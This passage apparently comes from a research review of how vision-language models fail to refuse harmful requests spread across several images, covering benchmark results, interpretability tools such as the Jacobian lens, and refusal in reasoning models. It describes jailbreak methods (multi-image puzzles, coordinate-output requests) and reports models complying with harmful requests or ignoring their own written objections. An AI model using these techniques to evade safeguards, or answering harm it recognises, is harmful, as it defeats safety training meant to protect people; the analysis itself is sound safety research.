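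About a quarter of LLaVA's replies were harmless because it misunderstood the request. Of the remaining replies, 62% were harmful, still below the rates of 71% to 88% for the open models built to take several images. Misunderstanding therefore explains much of LLaVA's apparent safety, but perhaps not all of it.

The rest may come from evasions, which are the hardest type to interpret. Chen and colleagues define an evasion as a harmless but unhelpful reply from a model that understood the harmful request. A weak model that doesn't know how to answer could write the same vague paragraph, and a judge can't tell the two cases apart by reading the reply. Some of LLaVA's evasions may therefore be failures of understanding or knowledge.

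LLaVA was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only one image. The researchers joined each item's pictures side by side into a single image, which probably made details and keywords harder to read. LLaVA's results reflect this workaround as well as its ability to reason.

### Testing the comparison with single pictures

One comparison in the paper used 546 of the original harmful questions, each presented once with a single picture and once with several. GPT-4o's harmful-response rate rose from 19.4% with one picture to 65.2% with several.

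| Model | Rise in harmful-response rate | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 points | 19.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9 points | 36.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 points | 26.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 31.2 points | 26.7% | 57.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 25.2 points | 60.3% | 85.5% |

The researchers made both versions from the same questions, using the same language model and image generator, which rules out differences in subject matter. But they selected the two sets differently, in a way that favours a high rate for several pictures.

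During construction, the researchers tested each multi-image item on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept it only if that model gave a harmful answer. If it didn't, they revised the item and tried again, for up to five rounds. They describe no such filter for the single-picture versions, which follow the method of an older benchmark. If two models tend to fail on the same items, filtering with one raises the other's rate as well:

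$$P(\text{GPT-4o fails} \mid \text{Qwen failed}) \;>\; P(\text{GPT-4o fails})$$

The multi-image column estimates the probability on the left. To compare it fairly with single pictures, we would need the one on the right.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the candidate items draw a harmful answer from any model 70% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, for an average of 40%. If the researchers test every item once on one model and keep only those that draw a harmful answer, seven-eighths of the remaining items are of the first kind, and a second model's rate on them is 62.5%. If the items differed more sharply, this filter could produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's. The size of the effect is unknown because the researchers didn't report rates for the items they rejected.

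The filter may also affect models unequally. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as the one used for filtering, had the highest harmful-response rate of any non-reasoning model in the full test. The two may share weaknesses, but that can't fully explain the result, because the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model had a much lower rate, 74%.

Some of the rise could also come from softer wording. Turning a direct question into one about several pictures meant rewriting the text less directly, and direct harmful wording triggers refusal most reliably. The keywords were spread differently too, so the two versions differ in much more than the number of pictures.

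Chen and colleagues cautiously conclude that relations between pictures are important factors correlated with unsafe replies. Their comparison shows that a model can refuse a question in one form and answer it in another, but it can't measure how much of the change comes from having to relate several pictures. A better test would keep the same text, keywords and pictures, and present the pictures either separately or joined into one image, as the researchers already did for LLaVA. It would also apply the same filter to both versions or use no filter.

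### Whether better reasoning raises the risk

Chen and colleagues think better reasoning can make a model less safe. Several open models fit this pattern. Kimi-VL's harmful-response rate was 74.7% in its ordinary version and 78.2% in its reasoning version. The rate was 85.3% for Skywork-R1V3, a reasoning model, and 81.4% for InternVL3-38B, which the researchers treat as its counterpart.

These increases are small, and fewer misunderstandings could account for much of them. A model that understands more requests can answer more of them harmfully, even if it is just as inclined to refuse. In the two Kimi models, misunderstandings fell from about 5.4% of all replies to 2.2%, which nearly matches the 3.5-point rise in harmful answers. In the other pair, they fell by about 1.5 points, less than half the rise.

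Model size does not consistently support the claim either. InternVL3's rate was 77.8% with 8 billion parameters, 81.4% with 38 billion and 74.3% with 78 billion. The closed models show the opposite of the claimed trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 64% of the items harmfully, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 39% and GPT-5.1 15%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this reversal. They suggest that models working near the limits of their ability focus on solving the puzzle and neglect safety, while the puzzles are easy enough for the strongest models to do both. They also report that attention is more concentrated when models give harmful answers, but this is a correlation in four models. The results for different relations don't seem to fit their explanation, which implies that the hardest relations should produce the most harmful answers. The paper claims that logical items are especially risky,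 but analogies, which belong to the logical group, produced the lowest rate of harmful answers for GPT-5.1, at 5%, and for each of the three Gemini models. All four models did worst, or nearly worst, on pictures of an event unfolding in order, which doesn't seem unusually difficult to reason about.

Safety training is at least as plausible an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have lower rates mainly because they refuse and name the harm, and their developers may have trained them on much more varied examples of harmful requests with images. Capability and safety training change together across models, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. It supports the narrower claim that a model with better inference can understand harmful requests that a weaker model would misunderstand, and that whether it then answers depends on how well its refusals cover those requests.

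MIR-SafetyBench has no harmless counterparts to its items, so a model could score well by refusing every complicated question about several pictures. GPT-5.1 is less likely to have done this, because 87% of its safe replies identified what was harmful. But a cautious model can also report harm where there is none, as the open models often did on MuPHI. Measuring how often GPT-5.1 does this would require harmless items with the same structure.

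### Results for newer models

The newest models tested in these papers are GPT-5.5 on MuPHI, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on MIR-SafetyBench, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on VLSU. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a later model and describes tests on disallowed requests that combine text and images. In general, GPT-6 Astra gave safe replies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's comparison model. It did slightly worse on hate content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

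This is encouraging, but a request that combines text and images might state the harm outright in the text or show it in the picture. The card's description doesn't separate such requests from those that are harmful only when the text and image are combined, and it doesn't mention harm spread over several pictures.

Other tests in the card come closer to compositional harm, although they use conversations rather than pictures. The conversations concern self-harm and violence, and the model typically has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. GPT-6 Astra improved on every set of these tests. OpenAI also reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a general increase in caution. These tests don't measure whether the model has also improved at inferring meaning from pictures.

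## How researchers test whether a hidden inference missed the refusal computation

When a model answers a request it should have refused, the reply seldom shows which step failed. For example, an assistant might answer "Buenos Aires" despite the operator's rule against discussing Argentina. It may have registered ice and water without identifying the glacier. It may have identified both landmarks but never connected them to each other or to the rule. It may have connected them too late, after the layers that produce refusals. It may have recognised in time that the rule applied but answered anyway, because that recognition has no influence on refusal. Or finding the capital may have left too little capacity for a check that the model would have made on an easier question.

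| Explanation | What measurements should find | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cue not seen | No trace of which landmark the photograph shows | Naming the landmark, or a clearer photograph |
| Parts not joined | Both landmarks, perhaps Argentina, but no sign that the rule applies | Supplying the missing conclusion before the refusal layers |
| Joined too late | The conclusion, first present after the refusal layers | Supplying the same conclusion earlier |
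| Recognised without effect | The conclusion, in time, with no movement towards refusal | A push towards refusal itself, but not a stronger conclusion |
| Crowded out | A conclusion, or an effect on refusal, that fades as the task gets harder | An easier task with the same photographs and rule |

Supplying the conclusion early should help the model refuse whether it never combined the parts or combined them too late, so this intervention can't distinguish these failures. To distinguish them, researchers have to measure when the conclusion appears without the intervention. Unlike the other explanations, crowding out describes a cause, since a hard task might delay the model in combining the parts or prevent it from doing so.

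Researchers can tell little from replies alone about whether a hidden inference missed the refusal computation. Xiao and colleagues found that 37% of unsafe replies ignored the risky part of the picture and 63% missed what it implied, but this split can't show which of the later failures occurred.

### The glacier example, layer by layer

Suppose a hypothetical 40-layer model computes whether to refuse in layers 20 to 28 and can still look up a capital at layer 32. The numbers are invented, and the stages overlap in a real model. The model receives the operator's rule, then the two photographs, then the question.

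In layers 1 to 10, the model combines patches of each photograph until the activations at the image tokens identify the Perito Moreno Glacier and the second landmark. If this fails, the activations represent only something like "ice" and "lake", and the model gets the capital wrong rather than failing to refuse. Missing a cue leads to a harmful answer only when the model can answer the written question without that cue.

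In layers 10 to 16, the model retrieves the fact that each landmark is in Argentina, and attention carries the country to the end of the question. By layer 18, attention has also brought in the rule, and the activations represent that the rule covers this request. The model can fail to join the parts at either point, and the capital lookup will still work. It might go straight from the glacier to Buenos Aires without using the country, or it might represent Argentina at layer 16 but never compare it with the rule.

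Suppose instead that the comparison with the rule finishes only at layer 30. The refusal layers have already run by then, but the capital lookup has not, so the model starts to answer. Once it has written "Buenos Aires", those words enter the next forward pass at the first layer, where the rule is easy to match. A model that names the city and then apologises would therefore fit late joining better than the other explanations.

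If the match is present at layer 18 but the activations don't move along the refusal direction between layers 20 and 28, the model detected the problem but this didn't trigger refusal. To test for crowding out, a researcher could change only the question, asking for the number of letters in the capital's name. The match might be clear for the easy question and faint for the hard one.

The result also depends on which tokens researchers probe. The rule comes before the photographs, so the image tokens can attend to it, and the model could match the photographs to the rule at those tokens, before it reaches the question. Researchers who probe only the last token could miss this and wrongly conclude that the model combined the rule and the photographs late or not at all.

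### The Jacobian lens

These tests depend on reading an unstated concept in the middle layers, where the logit lens often fails. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method intended for those layers, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change what the model says, immediately or at any later token.

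Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the residual stream at the last layer and the same or a later position $t'$. The derivative of one vector with respect to the other is a matrix called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

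In a single text, the Jacobian mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever that text happens to do with the concept. Averaging over many unrelated texts keeps mainly the general tendency. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then convert it to vocabulary scores in the usual way:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

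The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final vector into a score for each token. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, turns the formula into the logit lens. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them here.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" became visible only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. A five-layer difference between lenses could change whether a concept seems to arrive before or after the refusal layers. Gemma 3 4B accepts images, but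 this test used only text.

### Swapping the intermediate concept

A list with "spider" at the top could be a by-product of a calculation that happens elsewhere. Anthropic's short research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers test for this by changing the concept and checking whether the answer changes to match.

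Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. To swap a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The part of $h$ outside the span of the two vectors stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. The corresponding test in the glacier example would swap Argentina for Chile and look for "Santiago".

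Across 50 two-hop questions with randomly chosen targets, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the concept "spider" before it computed the number of legs. The timing is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly, without an intermediate step.

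The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this vector into two parts, a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part at its original value. Most of what the activations contain about a concept may therefore have little effect on this kind of reasoning, so a probe that can use all of it may detect information that the model barely uses to reach its answer.

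In a test that asked for several facts about the same thing, swaps between countries again worked best, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between numbers failed in all 48. Across all categories, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 of 192 at double strength. A failed swap for a less familiar concept could mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or only that the model's working representation of it doesn't match the vector for any one word.

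Gurnee and colleagues also say that the lens shows the model recognising an image of a face, but the face is ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters, so the model received text tokens. This shows that a model can recognise a shape laid out in text without naming it, but it isn't evidence that the lens works on photographs. Image tokens may use the residual stream differently from the text that Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over. Researchers would need to check the lens on pictures with known content before relying on it to tell when the model infers Argentina.

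Even on text, the lens returns a list of words without the relations between them. "Argentina", "rule" and "forbidden" could all appear because the model has concluded that the rule covers the photographs, or because it has just read the rule. This seriously limits the lens for studying compositional harm, where researchers need to know whether the model has combined the parts. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts. An extension handles longer words such as "blackmail", but researchers have to list them in advance.

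### Why a successful probe does not prove causation

A probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Residual-stream vectors contain thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred training examples, a linear probe can usually separate the examples perfectly under any labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on new examples removes much of this problem, but the probe may still rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right one, such as the word "Argentina" in the operator's rule.

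A probe may also detect information that the model uses for some other purpose. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of them. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and when it had to name a famous author, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was nearly uniform across the passages, though there were only eight. A probe for the language would have succeeded in every task, even though that representation affected the output in only some of them. Likewise, a model could use a representation of harm to answer the question "Is this request harmful?" but not use it when responding to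 the request itself.

Interventions need their own controls. Suresh and colleagues, who studied refusals of questions that an image can't answer, built a direction from questions their models had naturally refused or answered. They compared it with a random direction of the same size, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. They also built a control direction the same way as the real one, but with the labels "refused" and "answered" shuffled within each category of question. If the real direction had worked only because of the mix of topics, the shuffled one should have worked too.

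The real direction raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Where the researchers also tested random and shuffled directions as controls, the real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than the controls did, and neither control caused a clear increase. They tested only one random and one shuffled direction per model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the effects of such directions vary. Suresh and colleagues also caution that although the direction can control refusal, the unmodified model's refusals may not normally depend on it.

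Matched counterfactuals help with a different problem. They change the fact in question and keep everything else the same. In the glacier example, researchers could cross two sets of photographs, from Argentina (A) and Chile (C), with rules against discussing each country. If $s(p, r)$ is the score a probe gives when the photographs show country $p$ and the rule names country $r$, the signal that the rule applies is

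$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(A,A) + s(C,C)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(A,C) + s(C,A)\big]$$

Each side of the subtraction includes each country once in the photographs and once in the rule. A probe that responds only to Argentine scenery or only to the word "Argentina" therefore gives $M = 0$. $M$ can be positive only if the probe responds to the match between the photographs and the rule, which is the conclusion that should lead to refusal.

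Even a probe that passes this test may have found a signal that does not affect the reply. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) report in *Compositional Unalignment* that directions which detect compositional harm need not control refusal. A model may therefore recognize harm without this affecting its reply, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse.

### Safety concerns that appear before the reply

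The J-lens also shows that a model can form a safety judgement while it is still reading. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol and that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the lens on the post-trained model shows "safe" and "maximum" if the dose is 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it is 8,000 mg. The two versions differ only in the dose, so they form a matched counterfactual. The prompt also resembles compositional harm in a small way, since the danger comes from the drug and the amount together.

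The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Across ten prompts about hazards the user hadn't noticed, danger-related words were at or near the top of the post-trained model's list during the user's message. In the base model, they typically reached the top only during the reply, although the two models' replies were similar. Anthropic describes the change as the model acquiring the assistant's point of view. This matters for refusal because training can move a safety judgement to an earlier token, where everything that follows can use it.

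The Tylenol user isn't asking for anything prohibited, and the right response is a warning. The readouts also come without a swap, so they don't show that the reply's warning depends on the words in the lens. When a question follows a photograph, the model may have less opportunity to prepare, since it processes the photograph before it sees the question.

Gurnee and colleagues tested timing more directly with an experiment on avoiding a word. They used sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either that country or one the sentence was not describing. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in the early part of the middle layers (38% to 54% of the way through the model) left the model's ability to name the country largely intact, but made it about five times as likely to say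 "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect.

The model apparently needed the concept earlier to avoid it than to name it. This is some of the best evidence for the timing gap that late joining requires, and the task is fairly close to an operator's ban on a topic. But the researchers created the concept's absence themselves, in text, and tested 63 items. Nobody has shown that a picture delays a concept enough to have the same effect, and declining a request may not work like avoiding a word.

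The same work describes a parallel case, in which an internal objection was easy to read but had little influence on the text. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Just after that option, the word "BUT" rose sharply in the J-lens, much more than in the base model, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. When its reply started with a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. The influence of an internal objection thus depends on what the objection is about.

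### Attention entropy and the crowding-out explanation

The idea that hard puzzles crowd out safety draws on cognitive load theory, which holds that people under a heavy mental load tend to neglect secondary goals. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models' answers to MIR-SafetyBench by measuring attention entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many.

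When the model writes answer token $r$, attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives each token $k$ in the sequence a weight $p^{(\ell,h)}_{r,k}$, and each head's weights add up to 1. The entropy, averaged over the $H$ heads in the layer, is

$$\mathcal{H}^{(\ell)}_r = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k} p^{(\ell,h)}_{r,k}\,\log p^{(\ell,h)}_{r,k}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If it puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17.

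Chen and colleagues divided each answer into segments of roughly equal length, averaged the entropy within each segment, and subtracted the average for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones:

$$\Delta_{\ell,s} = \mu^{\text{safe}}_{\ell,s} - \mu^{\text{unsafe}}_{\ell,s}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means attention was more concentrated in the unsafe answers at layer $\ell$ and segment $s$. On items with several images, the two chat models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and MiniCPM-o 2.6, had positive differences across many layers. In the two reasoning models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, these differences appeared mainly in the early segments, which roughly correspond to the chain of thought. None of the four models showed a clear pattern on items with a single image.

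That contrast is interesting because if concentrated attention were simply a side effect of writing harmful instructions, we would expect it with single images too. But the analysis is correlational, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and it is a weak test of crowding out for several reasons.

The most important limitation is what the researchers counted as a safe answer. They excluded answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which presumably removed most plain refusals. Correct refusals were already rare in these four models, making up less than 4% of the safe replies to multi-image items, while 72% to 90% were evasions. The comparison is therefore largely between harmful answers and long, vague ones, and it provides little evidence about what happens inside a model when it refuses.

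Answer length may also affect entropy, because attention can spread more widely over a longer sequence. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's safe answers to multi-image items averaged 811 tokens and its unsafe ones 639, which could contribute to the gap in entropy. Length can't explain the result for GLM, whose safe and unsafe answers averaged almost the same number of tokens (2,480 and 2,487). The safe and unsafe answers also came from different items, which may have differed in difficulty and number of images.

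Entropy is low whether the model's attention concentrates on the operator's rule or on the glacier, so it doesn't show where the attention goes. The measurement also covers the answer itself, by which point compliance may already be determined, so concentrated attention could be a result of complying. To test for causation, researchers would change how widely attention spreads in otherwise identical runs and count the refusals.

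Gurnee and colleagues tested competition between tasks more directly, though without any safety content. They had a model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When those were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance. When they were citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, a token that had either the answer or a fruit also had the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control.

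A calculation can therefore push other content out of the tokens where it happens. But the fruits still appeared elsewhere in the copied sentence, and the calculation was impaired more than they were: its answer reached the top five words in 72% of trials, down from 95% when it was the only extra task. This fits a mild version of crowding out, in which a safety concern is missing at some tokens and present at others. It doesn't support the stronger version, in which solving the puzzle removes the concern altogether. However, the model had explicit instructions to keep the fruits in mind, and a calculation might more easily displace a concern that nobody mentioned.

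### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would keep the intent fixed and vary only how the model learns which country is meant. With the rule against discussing Argentina in place, the question about the capital could come with the country's name, one photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, or two photographs that identify the country only in combination. One of the pair could show Iguazú Falls, which Argentina shares with Brazil, and the other Mount Fitz Roy, on the border with Chile. Argentina is the only country the two landmarks have in common, so the model would need to recognise both. Each version would also need a control in which the rule names an unrelated country and the model should answer.

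Researchers would first check that the model can name each landmark, knows the capital and reliably declines when the question names Argentina. They would then examine every layer and token to find where Argentina becomes readable in the activations, where the match signal $M$ appears and where the activations move towards refusal. The question that names Argentina shows what a working refusal looks like in the same model. If the two-photograph version shows the same signals a few layers later, that suggests the model joined the parts late. If $M$ never appears, the model probably didn't join them.

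Researchers next alter the bridge concept. Suppose the model answers "Buenos Aires" to the two photographs, and swapping Argentina for Chile changes the answer to "Santiago". The model must then have inferred Argentina and used it, so it didn't miss the visual cue or associate a landmark directly with the city. The remaining possible failures are in the link between Argentina and the rule, or between the rule and refusal.

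Researchers could test those links by copying the match signal from the run with the country's name into the run with the photographs, at different layers. If the model starts to decline only when the signal enters before the refusal layers, its own signal was absent or late, and the earlier measurements should show which. If the model already had a signal of normal strength in time, and strengthening it changes nothing, recognition isn't connected to refusal. Researchers can then check the refusal computation by pushing the model's activations along the refusal direction. If the model declines, that computation can still act on these inputs, and the connection fails somewhere before it.

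Testing for crowding out requires changing the difficulty of the task while keeping the photographs and the rule the same. For example, the question could ask for the number of letters in the capital's name instead of the capital itself. Researchers should compare questions of similar length that the model can answer correctly, because a harder question can also reduce harmful answers by causing mistakes. If the match signal or the refusal rate falls steadily as difficulty rises, and an equally long but easy addition has no such effect, that is much stronger evidence of crowding out than attention entropy.

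Researchers would need to interpret failed interventions cautiously. Suppose a swap works 70% of the time when a model uses a concept, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, and never works otherwise. If both possibilities seem equally likely at first, one failed swap still leaves a 23% chance that the model was using the concept. Researchers should therefore test each intervention first on the version that includes the country's name, where they know what ought to happen, and run random and shuffled directions alongside it. The results are also likely to differ between items, so researchers should report the share of missed refusals that each explanation accounts for.

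Most of the components exist, but no published study appears to have combined them on the same items. The design would be harder to apply to refusals learned in training. The prompt would contain no rule to exchange, so researchers would have to change a detail in a picture that determines whether the request is harmful. The bridge concept might also be a situation with no one-word name, which the basic J-lens can't read or swap.

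## What changes when the reasoning is written out or moved into latent tokens

A harmful situation that no single word names is hard to read from a model's activations. A model that reasons in writing may describe the situation in a sentence, and it then processes that sentence like any other text. Suppose the assistant writes "both landmarks are in Argentina" before it answers. Even if the model first worked out the country too late for its refusal layers, the next forward pass starts with the word already there, in the same form as in the operator's rule. Writing also turns a conclusion drawn from pictures into words, which trigger refusal more readily than pictures do. (Written reasoning probably helps some models recall facts about pictured things for a similar reason.)

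A chain of thought therefore gives refusal more than one chance. If each of $n$ sentences had an independent probability $p$ of triggering refusal, the probability that at least one of them did so would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 10% chance per sentence, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 sentences would be 88% if the sentences were independent. They aren't, because a model that starts by planning an answer tends to carry on with the plan. The earlier the outcome becomes fixed, the less the later sentences add to the total chance.

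### Where refusal forms in a chain of thought

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with text-only prompts. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. An automated grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied more between chains than within a chain, which would not happen if the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scores for replies from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, so the finished reasoning almost completely determined the outcome.

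The researchers resampled the reasoning sentence by sentence to find where the outcome was settled. They kept the first sentence of a chain, had the model write the rest ten times, then kept the first two sentences and repeated the process. The outcome is settled once the new replies stop varying. They tested two of the models this way, each on 32 prompts for which different chains had led to opposite outcomes.

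In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a much larger model, the variation often disappeared after the first sentence. Two openings that restated the same request in nearly the same words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. This might explain the difference, but GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger model.

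A linear refusal direction still has some effect in these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one version from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens. Erasing the direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal in these models is evidently harder to separate from the rest of what they do, so a direction computed at one position may miss part of how a refusal develops.

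### Evidence that the outcome is fixed early

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about four text-based models, again including GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers trained a probe on activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95. A similar classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance. The signal predicting refusal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end.

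They also cut chains of thought short at various points and generated eight final replies from each. They measured disagreement among the eight replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that refuse. This measure would average 0.875 if each reply were a coin toss. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, disagreement was below 0.2 in every model. If all the cut-off chains were alike, a value of 0.2 would correspond to about 6% of replies going against the rest.

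The two studies are easier to reconcile if we split the variation in refusal into two parts. With $R = 1$ for a refusal and $R = 0$ otherwise,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{prompt}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{prompt})\big]$$

The first term covers differences between prompts, and the second covers differences between chains written for the same prompt. A probe at the first token can explain little beyond the first term, because chains for one prompt start from almost the same activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their 32 prompts because the second term was large. A model can therefore lean strongly one way on most prompts and still depend on its written reasoning for the difficult ones.

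Reasoning didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three models mostly became more willing to answer both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

The visible deliberation also had little effect on the final reply. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between sentences that favoured refusing and sentences that favoured complying. Of those switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of replies already went one way. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the reply toward the side the chain had switched to.

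Neither study used pictures or tested compositional harm. Most of their harmful prompts state the harm in words, so a model can detect it before it writes anything. In the two-photograph version of the glacier question, the model may not have inferred Argentina by the first token, in which case more of the inference would happen in the written reasoning. Ri and colleagues cite other work in which early activations predicted answers to easy questions much better than answers to hard ones, which is a reason to expect a difference for compositional harm, though that work didn't test for it.

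### What reasoning training did to refusal

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five vision-language models trained to reason with the four base models they were built from. The tests covered ten topics, with harmful requests given either as plain text or through pictures designed to get around refusal. GPT-4o-mini rated each response for harm from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as harmful. The reasoning models gave harmful responses 59.5% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the base models. (The paper's abstract gives a somewhat larger gap.) When the researchers rated only the answers, the gap was still about 26 points, so harmful text in the reasoning explains only a small part of it.

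They call this loss the reasoning tax. Their ratings suggest that it comes more from training than from reasoning itself, because safety often dropped most for plain requests, whose harm is explicit and takes no inference to see. On one of the two datasets, Mulberry-Qwen's average harm rating was 3.3 for plain requests, compared with 1.2 for its base model, and 4.3 for picture-based requests, compared with 3.9. The simplest explanation is that training on reasoning examples weakened refusals the base model had already learned. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to switch it on and off in the same model, as Ri and colleagues did with text.

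Mulberry-Llama, which Fang and colleagues single out as an exception that became slightly safer, was safer than its base model only on plain requests. On picture-based requests, its average harm rating was higher than its base model's in 18 of the 20 combinations of topic and dataset.

For three models, the paper also compares the rating of each chain of thought with the rating of its answer. When the reasoning was harmful, 90.9% of the answers were also harmful. The share of harmful chains that ended in a safe answer is less certain, because the paper gives 12.4% in one place and 16.9% in another, and neither is consistent with the 90.9% figure. The strong link doesn't show that harmful reasoning caused the harmful answers, since some requests may be more likely to produce both.

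The models date from early 2025, and later reasoning models vary widely. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused far fewer harmful scenes than the ordinary version. But GPT-5.1 had the lowest harmful-response rate on the test of requests spread over several pictures, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably weaken refusal.

### When the answer ignores the written objection

The clearest mismatch between written reasoning and an answer comes from a test of models that mark places in a picture. A user might ask such a model to draw a box around a glacier, and a robot or another program could then act on the coordinates. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues posed 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box (*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, October 2026). All five models refused less often when asked for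 a point or box, by 31 to 59 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of harm.

One of the five, VisionReasoner-7B, always writes a chain of thought before giving coordinates, so the researchers could score its reasoning and its answer separately. These are the results without any added safety instruction:

| Test | Reasoning argues for refusal (box requested) | Answer refuses (box requested) | Answer refuses (words requested) |
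|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-V, social bias | 64.5% | 0.6% | 86.1% |
| VLSU, direct harm | 12.5% | 3.9% | 41.0% |
| Asimov-2.0, physical safety | 3.0% | 3.0% | 20.1% |

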